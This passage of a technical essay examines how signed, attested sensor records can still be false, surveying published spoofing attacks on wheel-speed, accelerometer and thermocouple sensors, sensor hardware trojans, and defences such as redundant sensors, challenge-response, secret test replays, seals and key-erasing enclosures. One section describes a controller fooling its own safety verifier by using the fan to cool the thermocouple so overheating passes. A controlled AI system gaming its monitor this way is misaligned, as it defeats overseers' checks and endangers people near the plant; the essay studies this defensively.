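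### Wording the assumption

The wording should identify the chip and the period, because an interposer could have been in place for a week and gone before the inspection. It should cover delivery and installation as well as operation. It should mention theft of the key separately from tampering with the running machine, since a stolen key remains useful after the thief has left. And it must not offer the attestation report as evidence for the assumption on which the report itself depends. For the reactor's proof verifier, with the details in square brackets left for the engineers to fill in, it might read:

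> This certificate relies on records signed by the processor with chip ID [number] between [date] and [date], while it ran software with the hash [value]. It rests on the assumption that, from the processor's manufacture until the end of that period, nobody fitted a device that could observe or change its memory traffic, obtained its attestation key or root seed, or used a flaw in its hardware or firmware to alter the protected program or its attestation report. The evidence for this assumption is [delivery and inspection records], [the neutral host's record of everyone with physical or administrative access] and [the appraiser's record] of rejecting all other chip IDs and all firmware below version [number]. The processor's own attestation reports do not count as evidence for it. The manufacturer's threat model excludes [named physical attacks]. If any part of this assumption is false, the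 certificate supports no conclusion that depends on the affected records.

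## False readings with valid signatures

Even if every part of that assumption is true, so that the signing chip's key is secret and the log has honest witnesses, the contents of the reactor can still be 20 °C hotter than the reading. These protections apply to digital data, and the measurement can be wrong before it is digitized.

### Two situations with the same bits

In one run, the contents are at 120 °C and the fan is off. In another, the contents are at 140 °C, but the fan has cooled the thermocouple to 120 °C. If the amplifier's terminals are at 25 °C, the thermocouple produces 95 × 0.041 = 3.895 millivolts in both runs, and the converter outputs the same digits.

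More generally, let s be a physical situation, meaning everything that happens to the vessel, the sensor and the wiring during a run. Let B(s) be the bits that reach the signing chip, including when each one arrives. The record is then

record = F(B(s), z)

where z stands for all the other inputs, such as the keys, the challenge, the clock, the hashes in the attestation report and any random numbers in the signature. If B(s₁) = B(s₂), and z does not depend on which situation is the real one, then nothing in the record can depend on it either. Every check on the record therefore has the same chance of raising an alarm in both situations:

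P(alarm | s₁) = P(alarm | s₂)

A check that rejected 99% of runs with cooled thermocouples would also reject 99% of the runs without tampering that produce the same bits. Stronger cryptography would not help, because the chip never received the information that distinguishes the two kinds of run.

Real sensors are noisy, so two situations rarely produce exactly the same bits. Suppose the probability of any pattern in the bits differs by at most 5 percentage points between the two situations. A check can then catch false readings at most 5 percentage points more often than it raises false alarms. If engineers tolerate false alarms in 1% of honest runs, they will catch at most 6% of runs with false readings.

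Control theorists have a precise version of this limit. *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2012) calls an attack undetectable if every monitor of a given class misses it. The second part of that work gives the condition as

y(x₁, u, t) = y(x₂, 0, t) at all times t

where y is the sensors' output, x₁ and x₂ are two starting states and u is the attack. In words, the attacked system produces the output that an unattacked system would have produced from some other starting state. One special case is the "covert" attack, which changes the state of the system and also alters the measurements to cancel the visible effect. Heating the contents while cooling the thermocouple has this structure.

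Many attacks are hard to detect but not undetectable in this sense. According to *Analysis, detection and control of secure and safe cyber-physical control systems* (2026), an attack that escapes one common type of detector may be visible to another.

The limit also applies to the "provable contracts" that Tegmark and Omohundro propose to make violations physically impossible. In these contracts, secure hardware checks signatures and proofs before it allows a physical action. Such hardware could prevent the heater from being powered without an accepted proof, but the heater could still overheat because the same proof is acceptable in both runs.

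### What the argument leaves open

The argument applies to a fixed set of records and a fixed set of situations that could have produced them. Additional records may distinguish the two runs. If the log also contains the fan's setting, the records of the cooled run and the honest run differ, even though the recorded temperatures are identical. Another sensor elsewhere in the vessel might also distinguish them.

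Knowing how the run began also helps. *Dynamic Attack Detection in Cyber-Physical Systems with Side Initial State Information* (2015) proves that the set of undetectable attacks depends on what the detector knows about the system's initial state. If the detector knows that state completely, an attack goes undetected only when its total effect on the readings is zero. At the reactor, if engineers know that the contents started at 105 °C and how much energy the heater has supplied since, they can estimate the current temperature. But the chemical reaction also produces heat. If the engineers can predict the temperature only to within 20 °C, a reading that is 20 °C too low will not stand out.

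Shoukry, Martin and colleagues (2016), in *Attack Resilience and Recovery using Physical Challenge Response Authentication for Active Sensors*, write that no amount of processing can repair sensor data if someone manipulated the signal before it was digitized. They consider thermometers especially exposed because a thermometer responds to whatever heat reaches it. The same-bits argument supports their claim for the record of a single thermometer, but the claim is too strong as a general rule. They mention that comparing a car's GPS position with its odometer may reveal that one of the two is wrong. People can also inspect the equipment, or change something in the vessel and see whether the reading responds.

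The argument does not establish that anyone can create the second situation. Whether someone can depends on the sensor, and finding out takes experiments.

### Five places where a reading can become false

At the reactor, a false reading can originate in any of five places before the signing chip.

| Place | Example at the reactor | Assumption that fails | Experiment on a similar attack |
|---|---|---|---|
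| The quantity near the probe | A fan cools the thermocouple | A1 | Magnetic fields at a wheel-speed sensor |
| The sensing element | Something other than heat changes the element's output | A2 | Sound against accelerometers |
| The analog wiring and amplifier | The wire picks up radio waves | A2, A3 | Radio interference with thermometers |
| The sensor's position | The thermocouple sits too far from the contents | A1 | None of the four described here |
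| Hardware altered before installation | A supplier delivers a modified amplifier | A2, A3 or A4 | Hidden triggers in 14 sensors |

Misplacing a sensor takes no equipment and may be accidental. If a fitter pushes a thermocouple only halfway into its pocket, its readings will be false but still carry valid signatures.

*Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses* (Giechaskiel and Rasmussen, 2020) surveys the research that covers the rows for the sensing element and the wiring. In these attacks, a signal enters through a part never meant for communication and causes a mismatch between the physical quantity and its digital value. Giechaskiel and Rasmussen write that cryptography has largely solved the problem of protecting data between digital devices, but that there is no way to authenticate the measurement itself.

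### Magnetic fields at a wheel-speed sensor

A car's anti-lock brakes rely on measurements of each wheel's speed. A toothed metal ring turns with the wheel, past a magnet and a coil. Each passing tooth changes the magnetic field, so the coil's voltage oscillates faster as the wheel speeds up.

In *Noninvasive Spoofing Attacks For Anti-lock Braking Systems*, Shoukry, Martin and colleagues (2013) put a circuit board less than a millimetre thick into the gap between the ring and the sensor. One flat coil on the board measured the real field. Four others produced an opposing field to cancel it and a new field matching the speed the attacker had chosen. The sensor stayed intact and correctly reported the field around it.

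The researchers tested this on a bench where a motor turned a ring in front of two Mazda sensors. One sensor supplied the true speed and the other was the target. When they added a field without cancelling the real one, the reported speed was wrong but they could not control it. When they also cancelled the real field, the reported speed followed the one they chose almost exactly. A fresh small battery could power the device for more than five days while it waited for a radio command, or for about three hours during an attack.

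The effect on a car was studied only in simulation. The driver brakes on ice, and the attack makes the right rear wheel's speed read zero. The brake computer then stops braking that wheel, and the car slides off the road.

### How fast signals become steady errors

A vessel's temperature changes slowly, so designers filter out anything that oscillates quickly. Giechaskiel and Rasmussen explain why this filtering often fails to stop radio waves, even though they oscillate hundreds of millions of times a second. Wires and circuit-board tracks act as antennas that bring an attacker's signal into the circuit, and imperfect components then turn it into something that looks like a reading.

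An ideal amplifier multiplies its input v by a constant. A real one also adds a small amount that depends on the square of the input:

output = a₁v + a₂v²

If the interference is v = V sin ωt, then

v² = V²/2 − (V²/2) cos 2ωt

A filter after the amplifier removes the oscillating parts but leaves the constant part, a₂V²/2, which looks exactly like the steady voltage that a slightly different temperature would produce. Doubling the amplitude of the interference quadruples this error.

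Giechaskiel and Rasmussen list five weaknesses behind the attacks they reviewed: resonance, non-linear components like this amplifier, inadequate filtering, poor shielding, and software that samples or processes the signal carelessly. The effects range from disrupting a reading to controlling it completely. At the time of their review, researchers had openly carried out such attacks only in laboratories, so the results are evidence that the attacks are possible but don't measure how often they happen.

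### Sound against accelerometers

The accelerometers in phones and fitness trackers contain a tiny mass on springs. Acceleration moves the mass, and the chip converts its displacement into a number. Sound can also move the mass, especially at the frequency where it naturally vibrates.

In *WALNUT* (2017), Trippel, Weisse and colleagues tested two units each of 20 accelerometer models from five manufacturers. They hung a speaker 10 cm above the sensors and played tones from 2 to 30 kHz at about 110 decibels. In 15 models, the sound got through the filter and made the readings fluctuate. In 13, it overloaded the amplifier, which cut off one side of the wave more than the other, producing a steady false acceleration reading.

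An attacker can also turn fluctuating readings into steady ones by choosing the right tone. Suppose a sensor takes 150 readings a second and the tone is 3,300 Hz. The sound completes 22 cycles between readings, so each reading samples the wave at the same point and the sensor reports a constant acceleration. With this method, the researchers controlled the readings for a second or two on sensors with irregular timing, and for up to 30 seconds on some others. By overloading the amplifier, they could control the readings for as long as they liked. They used both methods to make readings trace the word "WALNUT".

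Two units of the same model always reacted alike, so an attacker could buy a copy of the target's sensor and practise on it. Most of the vulnerable models were digital, with the mass and the converter in a single package, and a signing circuit inside that package would have signed the false values.

Trippel and colleagues used a $5 speaker to add 3,000 false steps an hour to a Fitbit's count. They also played a specially made music file through a phone's own speaker, and the sound controlled the accelerometer that an app was using to steer a toy car.

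Later work increased the range. According to Giechaskiel and Rasmussen, *Injected and Delivered* (2018) demonstrated control of gyroscopes, which measure rotation, from up to 7.8 m away using sound of up to 135 decibels. The affected products included scooters and virtual-reality headsets. Sound is unlikely to affect a thermocouple, which has no moving parts, but it could matter to a plant that relies on vibration sensors.

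### Radio waves against thermometers

Thermocouples are vulnerable to radio waves because their voltage is so small. In *Trick or Heat?* (2019), Tu, Rodriguez and colleagues transmitted at no more than 4 watts, and they say their method would fit in a device like a walkie-talkie with an adjustable signal. The radio waves cause a steady error in the amplifier's input transistors. In one common type of transistor, interference of V millivolts changes the normal current by a fraction (V/25.7)²/4, so 5 millivolts changes it by about 1%.

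Researchers connected a metre-long type K thermocouple, the same type as the reactor's, to a widely sold amplifier board. A 589 MHz signal lowered the reading by about 56 °C from 3 m away and by 909 °C from 10 cm. An attacker would need to lower the reading by only about 20 °C to overheat the reactor. Shielding the thermocouple did not prevent the attack. By varying the signal's strength from 1 m away, the researchers made a shielded thermocouple's readings spell "HI".

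They then attacked an incubator for newborn babies. Lowering its skin-temperature reading made the incubator turn up the heat. An alarm sounds if the reading differs from the set temperature by more than 1 °C, but an attacker can stay within that margin by increasing the signal slowly while the heater compensates. The air reached 38.5 °C in less than ten minutes without setting off any alarm. Raising the reading cooled the incubator from 36 to 29 °C. The signal could still lower the reading by 4.5 °C from the next room, through a wall 15 cm thick.

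The same attack can put false values into permanent records. Laboratories use "traceable" thermometers to document that vaccines have stayed at a safe temperature. From half a metre away, the researchers changed the reading on one such thermometer from 26 °C to 49 °C, and also to 20 °C. Signing the thermometer's records would only have made the false readings look more reliable.

The signal affected some products less. In an industrial test chamber with a type K thermocouple, it moved the reading by only about 3 °C in either direction, even from 10 cm away. The 56 °C figure is therefore a poor guide to what would happen at a particular plant. But 3 °C is still more than the 2 °C that the reactor's proof allows.

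### Circuits altered before installation

The radio attack works only if the circuit already has a weakness, but someone in the supply chain could add one. In *SenTrojan*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) modified the analog circuits of 14 sensors so that light, sound, ultrasound or radio waves would trigger false readings. The attacker needs no access to software, so an attestation report would contain the same hashes before, during and after the attack.

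One design adds a small circuit that replaces the sensor's output with a fixed voltage when it detects a signal of a particular strength or frequency. In two temperature sensors, light falling on an added photodiode triggered the circuit, and the reading stuck at a false low value, which would make a temperature controller heat continuously. The trigger worked in 100% of 50 trials on one sensor and 96% on the other, and normal use never set off the circuit.

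The other design changes an existing part. In a temperature-controlled power outlet, the researchers only lengthened the sensor's wires from 1 cm to 10 cm. Radio waves could shift the reading by −2.2 to +5.6 °C with the original wires and by −11.6 to +27.1 °C with the longer ones. An inspector comparing the circuit board with the manufacturer's drawings would find nothing wrong.

Until someone triggered them, the modified sensors' output differed from that of unmodified sensors by between 0 and about 2.2% on average. For a temperature sensor at 80 °C, 2.2% would be 1.8 °C if the comparison was in degrees, and a technician might notice that during a careful calibration. Calibration would not reveal the trigger, because the technician has no reason to shine the right light or transmit at the right frequency.

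Most of the altered circuits were prototypes on separate boards. To show that the circuits could be small, the researchers built one into a microphone module, where it took up about 6 by 2 mm. They mention runaway chemical reactors as a possible consequence, but did not test a reactor.

### The controller cools the thermocouple

Now suppose that no attacker is near the reactor. The controller is allowed to run the heater and the fan, and the proof verifier still uses the original condition, R + 2 + 15 < 150. The fan makes the reading too low by an amount proportional to its speed, reaching 20 °C at full speed. The contents warm at the full 3 °C per minute.

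| Minute | Contents | Fan | Reading | Calculated limit for the next block | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 105 °C | Off | 105 °C | 122 °C | Accept |
| 5 | 120 °C | Off | 120 °C | 137 °C | Accept |
| 10 | 135 °C | 75% | 120 °C | 137 °C | Accept |
| 15 | 150 °C | 100% | 130 °C | 147 °C | Accept |
| 20 | 165 °C | 100% | 145 °C | 162 °C | Reject |

If the fan had been off, the proof verifier would have rejected the block at minute 10, with the contents at 135 °C. With the fan on, it rejects a block only once the contents are 15 °C over the limit.

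Every reading in the table has a valid signature, answers a current challenge and carries the right sequence number. The log is complete, and the microcontroller runs exactly the program in its attestation report. The temperatures also look ordinary, because a run in which the contents really rose to 120 °C, stayed there for five minutes and then rose to 130 °C would have produced the same readings.

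An outside attacker has a harder job than the controller, because they need equipment and a way to get close to the sensor. Tu and colleagues assume that the attacker can also see the readings or the heating lights while tuning the signal. Locks, guards and metal enclosures make this more difficult. The controller already receives every reading and runs the fan as part of its normal work. An inspector who came later would find the right thermocouple in the right place, with undamaged wiring and the expected software.

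In the closest experimental parallel, Trippel and colleagues played a music file through a phone's speaker and made the phone's accelerometer produce false readings. People designed the file to do this, so the experiment is evidence that a system's outputs can affect its sensors, but not that a controller would learn to do this through training.

The research on sensor attacks is of little help here because much of it excludes changes to the measured quantity. Giechaskiel and Rasmussen leave out heating a temperature sensor with an open flame. Tu and colleagues do not consider an operator who directly changes the temperature around the sensor. The 2016 paper by Shoukry and colleagues assumes that nobody can compromise the thing the sensor measures. These limits are reasonable for a study of attacks by outsiders, but a certificate with the same limits would exclude something the certified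 system does in normal operation.

### The thermocouple's surroundings in the world model

Recording the fan's setting does not stop this unless the world model also connects the fan to the reading. The allowance suggested earlier, 20 °C times the fan's setting, makes that connection, but the 20 °C figure holds only under certain conditions, which a simple model of the heat flow shows.

The thermocouple gains heat from the contents and loses it to the air. Let T be the temperature of the contents and Tₐ that of the air. The junction settles somewhere between them, at

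T₁ = (1 − q)T + qTₐ

where q is the air's share of the influence, which grows with the fan's speed. The reading is then too low by q(T − Tₐ). If q is 1/6 at full speed, the contents are at 140 °C and the air is at 20 °C, the error is 120/6 = 20 °C.

On a winter day with the air at 0 °C, the same fan causes an error of 140/6 ≈ 23 °C. At full fan speed, the allowance of 20 °C lets the heater run at any reading below 113 °C. If the reading is 112 °C, the usual error of 2 °C means the junction may be at 114 °C and the contents at 114 × 6/5 = 136.8 °C. Five minutes later, the contents may be at 151.8 °C. A proof based on summer experiments would therefore fail in January. A controller that gained from low readings could do best on the coldest days.

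The proof should therefore limit the temperature of the contents directly:

T ≤ (R + 2 − qTₐ) / (1 − q)

using the coldest air that the building can contain. For air at 0 °C and the fan at full speed, the heater may then run only below 110.5 °C.

Taking the fan away from the controller would remove this route, but the controller also runs the stirrer and the cooling jacket. If it stops the stirrer and turns on the jacket, the liquid at the wall, where the thermocouple sits, cools while the heater warms the core. A world model with a single temperature for the contents cannot represent this difference, so no proof based on it can account for it. The model needs separate temperatures for the core, the liquid at the wall and the thermocouple, and a description of how every actuator affects each of them. The proof then has to cover every combination of commands the controller may give.

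That could take a lot of work, but the engineers can reduce it by forbidding some combinations. For example, a simple electrical interlock could cut the heater's power whenever the stirrer is off or the jacket is on. The proof would then depend on the interlock, which is much easier to test than a model of still liquid in a half-cooled vessel.

Even a detailed model covers only the influences its authors thought of. It might include the fan, the jacket and the winter air, but not a contractor holding an ice pack against the vessel wall. The engineers need evidence from outside the record to rule out this kind of interference.

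## Redundant sensors, physical challenges, seals and enclosures

An ice pack on the outside of a vessel cools the thermocouple at the wall but has little effect on a thermometer in the middle of the liquid. Engineers who use several instruments can therefore assume that at most a stated number give false readings at any one time, which is a weaker assumption than that all of them are right, and easier to defend. They can support it by testing instruments at times an attacker can't predict, and by using seals and enclosures that show when someone has opened them.

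### Three thermometers for one false reading

Suppose n thermometers measure the same temperature T. Up to s of them may read anything, the rest read within e of T, and nobody knows which are which. A procedure that always estimates T to within e exists only if n is at least 2s + 1.

Fewer thermometers are not enough. Suppose n = 2s and e = 2 °C, and half the thermometers read 120 °C while the other half read 140 °C. The contents may be at 120 °C with the second half false, or at 140 °C with the first half false. Both cases involve only s false thermometers and produce the same readings, so no calculation can tell them apart. The same argument applies with fewer than 2s thermometers, because they can be split into two groups of at most s.

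With 2s + 1 thermometers, of which at most s are false, the median reading is within e of the true temperature T, even when it comes from a false thermometer. If the median were above T + e, then it and the s readings above it would all be false, which is one more than the assumption allows. The same reasoning rules out a median below T − e. Correcting one false reading takes three thermometers, and correcting two takes five.

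Detecting a false reading requires less redundancy than correcting it. *Sensor Attack Detection Method for Encrypted State Observers* (2025) requires a system that can do without any k of its sensors to detect attacks on k of them, whereas correction requires one that can do without any 2k. Two sound thermometers at the reactor never differ by more than 4 °C, so a larger difference shows that one reading is false, though not which one. A false reading within 4 °C of a sound one goes undetected, but it is at most 6 °C from the true temperature.

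The reactor can use this well because it has a safe response, which is to turn off the heater. The proof verifier could use the highest reading as R. As long as one thermometer is sound, the contents are at most 2 °C hotter than R, and the condition R + 2 + 15 < 150 still protects the vessel. Two thermometers therefore guard against one false reading, but one thermometer that reads falsely high can stop production.

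### Sensors that measure different things

A plant may have one thermometer in the core, one at the wall and one in the outlet of the cooling jacket. At any single moment they measure three different quantities and can't check one another. Over several minutes they can, because heat flows between these places in a way the world model describes. Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, worked out how many false sensors such a system can tolerate. Their model is

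x(t + 1) = A x(t)

y(t) = C x(t) + a(t)

where x is the state of the system, A describes how it changes in one step, C describes what each sensor measures and y is the list of readings. The attacker adds a(t), which can be of any size but affects at most s sensors, the same ones throughout.

A system is "observable" if its readings over time determine its state. Shoukry and Tabuada (2013) state in *Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks* that the state can be recovered despite s false sensors if and only if the system stays observable after any 2s sensors are removed.

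The proof resembles the one for thermometers. Suppose the condition fails, so that two different states, x and x′, give the same readings on all but 2s sensors. If half of those 2s sensors show what x would produce and the other half show what x′ would produce, either state can explain the whole record with s false sensors. Conversely, if two different states can each explain a record with at most s false sensors, they agree on all but at most 2s sensors. The sensors on which they agree cannot distinguish the two states, so the system is not observable from those sensors alone.

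The number of sensors alone doesn't determine how many false ones a plant can tolerate. Suppose the plant's state is its temperature T and the rate h at which T rises, with h constant for a few minutes. A thermometer reveals both, since readings of 120 °C and then 122 °C a minute later mean that h is 2 °C per minute. A heat-flow meter might reveal only h, however long it runs. If the plant has three thermometers and two heat-flow meters, removing any two sensors leaves at least one thermometer, so the plant can tolerate one false sensor. Removing four may leave only a heat-flow meter, so it can't tolerate two false sensors, although a plant with five thermometers could.

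No arrangement can tolerate the loss of half its sensors. Fawzi and colleagues also prove that almost all systems can tolerate the largest number of losses below that limit, but "almost all" refers to systems with randomly chosen coefficients. In real plants, many sensors give no information about part of the state, as in the example. *Sparsity in control problems* (2026), a survey, still gives the removal of 2s sensors as the governing condition.

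*Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise* (2015) notes that the theorem's condition guarantees an exact answer only if the model is exact and the readings have no noise. At the reactor, calculating the core's temperature from the jacket's outlet temperature might turn an error of a tenth of a degree into an error of several degrees. The result would then be useless, even though the plant would pass the test for observability. Al-Eryani (2026), in *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*, found that an error of a fraction of a percent in a fitted model could change the calculated number of tolerable false channels by a factor of three. Engineers who quote such a number should also state how much error it can withstand.

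The calculations can be heavy for large systems. Mao, Mitra and colleagues (2021), in *On the Computational Complexity of the Secure State-Reconstruction Problem*, prove that recovering the state is NP-hard in general (no known method is fast in every case) and that even checking the condition is hard. They also identify an easy case, in which each basic pattern of growth or decay in the system is visible to at least 2s + 1 sensors, though not necessarily the same sensors for every pattern. A reactor with ten sensors has only 45 pairs to remove, so the engineers can check them all.

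Al-Eryani studies a mobile network in which a monitor takes over from a learned controller when the network nears an unsafe state. Many of the monitor's inputs come from phones. A phone that deliberately causes bad reception and reports it accurately doesn't violate data integrity, just as a thermocouple doesn't when it accurately reports the effect of a fan. Al-Eryani proves that the monitor needs only the part of the state that determines whether the system is safe. In the network studied, this let the monitor tolerate two or three false channels instead of one, depending on how the safety condition was worded.

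Trusted channels helped more. The tolerable number rose from two to six once three counters that no phone could influence were enough to determine the state by themselves. For the reactor, this suggests spending on a few instruments that the controller and visitors can't influence before adding more thermocouples at the wall.

### Causes that hit every sensor

Three thermocouples are much better than one only if they fail for different reasons. Suppose each is false 1% of the time, independently of the others, and the proof verifier goes by two out of three. The vote fails when at least two are false:

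3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ = 0.000298, or about 0.03%

Now suppose that a tenth of the false readings come from causes that affect all three thermocouples at once. Each is still false 1% of the time, but 0.1% is shared and 0.9% is independent. The vote then fails with probability

0.001 + 0.999 × (3 × 0.009² × 0.991 + 0.009³) ≈ 0.00124, or about 0.12%

| Arrangement | Failure if all causes are independent | Failure if a tenth hit every sensor |
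|---|---|---|
| One thermocouple | 1% | 1% |
| Two out of three | 0.03% | 0.12% |
| Three out of five | 0.001% | 0.10% |

Two more thermocouples would reduce independent failures by a factor of thirty, but would hardly change the total if the sensors share a cause of failure. No number of identical sensors can bring the total below 0.1%.

The shared part could be far larger than a tenth. One fan cools every thermocouple on the same wall, and one transmitter may disturb every amplifier in the same cabinet. Sensors of the same model may also react alike to an attack, as accelerometers did in tests by Trippel and colleagues. Because an attacker chooses the method, a percentage from maintenance records is weak evidence of how often an attack will affect all three sensors.

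Engineers can reduce the weaknesses that redundant sensors share by varying their location, physical principle, electronics and supplier. For example, a thermocouple might measure temperature at the wall while a resistance thermometer with its own amplifier measures it in the core. For some liquids in a closed vessel, pressure rises predictably with temperature, so a pressure gauge can provide a third estimate that a fan on the wall can't easily bias. Each instrument also needs its own signing key, because a single stolen key could otherwise be used to forge all three readings.

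### Switching off the signal to find an intruder

The 2016 paper in which Shoukry and colleagues argued that processing can't repair a manipulated signal also proposes a defence, PyCRA. It works for active sensors, which send out energy and measure what comes back, as radar does:

1. At a random moment, the sensor stops transmitting.
2. The object under measurement produces no signal of its own, so the received signal should fade to nothing.
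3. If a signal remains, it comes from somewhere else and the sensor raises an alarm.

An attacker who notices the silence can stop transmitting too, but no hardware stops instantly. The sensor's own signal also takes time to fade. In one example it took 35 milliseconds, against 2 for the attacker's. PyCRA therefore uses a model of the sensor to predict the fading signal ŷ, and compares it with the received signal y over T samples:

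g = (1/T) Σ (y − ŷ)²

It raises the alarm when g exceeds a threshold set according to the normal noise.

The team tested this on a wheel-speed sensor beside a turning Mazda gear ring, with a second coil as the attacker. In more than 30 experiments, PyCRA reliably detected attacks if the attacker needed 500 to 700 microseconds to switch off. Sampling three times as fast lowered this threshold to between 100 and 200 microseconds. The team's survey of commercial coils suggested that a real attacker would need far more than 200 microseconds. PyCRA could usually work out within 10 to 15 milliseconds which of two frequencies was false, so that the sensor could keep reporting the true speed.

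The attacker must also guess when the silence ends. PyCRA makes this harder by resuming its signal at reduced strength, which makes it difficult to distinguish from noise. In theory, cutting the strength to a third makes the attacker's delay nine times as long. Even an attacker with only a 0.1% chance of making a mistake at each challenge has at least a 63% chance of being exposed within 1,000 challenges.

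Shoukry and colleagues also used the method to detect eavesdropping on radio-frequency identification (RFID) tags. An antenna close enough to overhear a tag draws a little energy from the tag reader's field, and PyCRA detected every such antenna in over an hour of recordings.

These results hold for an attacker who can't touch the sensor or its wiring or alter the object it measures. Ageing or temperature changes can make the model less accurate, which makes attacks harder to detect, and faster hardware would shorten the delay that reveals an attack. The main limit for the reactor is that a thermocouple is passive, so it has no transmission to switch off.

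The engineers could try something similar by short-circuiting the amplifier's input at random moments. The reading should then drop to the temperature of the terminals, and a leftover offset would point to interference. But the thermocouple's wire may be the antenna that collects the radio waves, in which case the short circuit would remove the interference along with the signal, and the test would miss the attack. It would also miss the fan, because the fan really does cool the thermocouple. A separate timer could test for the fan more directly by cutting its power at random moments. If the fan was holding the reading down from 140 to 120 °C, the reading will climb over the next few minutes even with the heater off.

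### Replaying a secret set of tests

Arms inspectors have a related problem, because the host country may have the measuring instrument to itself for days before an inspection, to check that it's safe and leaks no secrets, and could tamper with it then. In *Differential Fuzz Testing to Detect Tampering in Sensor Systems*, Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues (2025) propose that the inspectors first run the instrument through a long series of random settings and keep both the settings and the results secret. When they get the instrument back, they repeat the series and compare the results.

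They tried it on a gamma-ray detector with a small caesium source. Each run consisted of 100 measurements, and each measurement sorted gamma rays into 1,024 energy channels. For counts p before and p′ after, they calculated

χ² = (1/1024) Σ (p − p′)² / (p + p′)

which is near 1 if the counts differ only by chance.

In one attack, hidden code duplicated 10% of the counts between 2 and 3 p.m. to make a warhead missing a tenth of its material look complete. The tests set the instrument's clock to random times between 1 and 4 p.m., and 38 of the 100 comparisons exceeded the alarm threshold of 2, compared with none on the untampered instrument. The attack code replaced functions in a shared software library, so a hash of the measuring program alone would not have revealed it.

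Another attack pushed the total count towards the value that inspectors expected. It set off the alarm 70 times in 100, but this time the researchers had to raise the threshold to 4 because the detector had drifted. Even then, one comparison on the untampered instrument exceeded the threshold, probably because of a start-up effect.

Vavrek and colleagues acknowledge that a better attack would activate only under a condition that the tests never create. Code that runs only when plutonium is present would not run during tests with caesium. If the random settings trigger the hidden code one time in a thousand, 100 tests have less than a 10% chance of exposing it. An altered reactor instrument might read low only when the temperature is above 130 °C and rising quickly, so tests in a slowly warming bath would miss it.

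Drift is the other difficulty. The researchers ran both series in the same place within a few hours, which left little time for drift. A thermocouple that has spent a year on a reactor will have changed a little without any tampering, and a threshold that allows for this change can also hide a small amount of tampering.

Dismantling an instrument can reveal what tests miss, but inspectors won't want to use it afterwards. *Defining the Questions*, by Hauck, MacArthur and colleagues, describes a solution based on random selection, in which the host supplies several identical copies and the inspectors choose one to use and another to dismantle. If a cheat alters five of ten copies, there is a 28% chance that the inspectors use an altered one and dismantle a sound one. Dismantling four copies reduces the cheat's best chance to 11%.

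The inspectors' choice of copy must also be truly random, and the host must not be able to swap the chosen copy afterwards. Hauck and colleagues warn that a host could swap components during a staged distraction or use time pressure to steer inspectors towards the easiest copy to reach. They recommend sealing each component as soon as inspectors select it.

### The record of broken seals

A seal is a device that leaves evidence of entry but, unlike a lock, isn't meant to keep anyone out. To defeat a seal, an attacker has to open it and then close or replace it without the inspector noticing.

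Roger Johnston's team at Los Alamos National Laboratory spent about fifteen years trying to defeat tamper-indicating seals. *Vulnerability assessment of passive tamper-indicating seals* reports that the team defeated all 79 types it examined, and Johnston and Garcia report the same for 94 types, many of them in wide use. In an earlier round, according to the laboratory, defeats took between three seconds and two hours. *New Research on Tamper-Indicating Seals* (Johnston, 2006) gives the fullest results, covering 393 attacks on 244 types of seal. The figures below are for the fastest attack on each type, by one practised person with simple tools.

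| | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Time to defeat the seal | 1.4 minutes | 43 seconds |
| Tools and supplies | $78 | $5 |
| Cost of attacking another seal of the same design | 62 cents | 9 cents |
| Time to devise the attack | 2.3 hours | 12 minutes |

Price was a poor guide to a seal's quality, since each extra dollar added an average of 0.3 seconds to the time needed to defeat it. Johnston and Warner (2010), in *Better Approaches to Physical Tamper Detection*, say that more than half of the 244 seal types protected something critical and that 19% played a role in nuclear safeguards.

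The evidence for these defeats varies in strength. The team proved 7% of the attacks in blind or double-blind tests with the people who used or inspected the seals, and another 7% in less formal tests. For 52%, users agreed that the attack would work after seeing a demonstration or hearing a description. The remaining 34% rest on the team's judgement. A separate trial supports the team's pessimism about inspectors. In that trial, 71 specialists in tamper detection examined packages that a college student might have opened, and did no better than random guessing.

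These results are also old, and newer seals may be better. Still, the contractor with an hour beside the reactor would have had time to defeat about forty average seals. A plant that wants to rely on a seal should first pay someone to attack it. Johnston found simple, cheap countermeasures for 60% of the attacks, mostly changes to how people install and inspect the seals. Inspectors need to practise on seals that someone has opened and repaired.

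Even a good seal reveals tampering only when someone inspects it. With weekly inspections, the reactor may run 2,016 heating blocks before anyone discovers a broken seal, and every reading since the seal was last found intact becomes doubtful. Daily inspections reduce this to 288 blocks. More frequent inspections help less if someone has carefully repaired the seal. Three inspections would catch 87.5% of repairs if each had an independent 50% chance of spotting one, but an inspector who misses a repair once will probably miss it again.

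Johnston argues that ordinary seals have a basic flaw. They must store the evidence of tampering until someone inspects them, so an intruder can erase that evidence or fit a counterfeit seal. His team built prototypes that instead store a secret at installation and erase it when opened. An intruder can't restore the erased secret, so its absence shows an inspector that someone has opened the seal.

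Johnston and Warner apply the same idea to alarms. An intruder can block an alarm signal, so the device should instead keep sending an "all OK" code that only the owner can predict, and a missing code should be treated as an alarm. This suits the reactor, where the heater could run only while the codes keep arriving. A forger has a one in 256 chance of guessing a one-byte code, and about a one in 17 million chance of guessing three in a row.

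### Enclosures that erase their keys

The reactor's signing key can serve as the secret in such a seal. The engineers would put the amplifier, converter, microcontroller and signing chip in one box with a fine wire mesh in its walls and a circuit that constantly measures the mesh. Drilling or cutting changes the measurement, and the circuit automatically erases the key, which is called zeroisation. The instrument can then no longer sign readings, so the proof verifier accepts nothing from it and the heater stays off. Erasing the key doesn't affect records already in a witnessed log.

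*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), a study that ARIA commissioned, proposes enclosures of this kind for AI chips. A small processor would check what each chip does, for example how much computation goes into a training run, and the enclosure would stop the chip's owner from interfering with the checks. The study compares three types of enclosure.

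| Type | What opening it does | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Tamper-evident | Leaves a trace for an inspector | Nothing happens until someone inspects it |
| Key derived from the wall itself | Changes the electrical properties that produce the key, so the device can't recreate it | Recreating the key may take seconds, and an attacker might read it from the chip during use |
| Tamper-responsive | Triggers sensors that erase keys or disable the chip | Needs a battery and can react to a false alarm |

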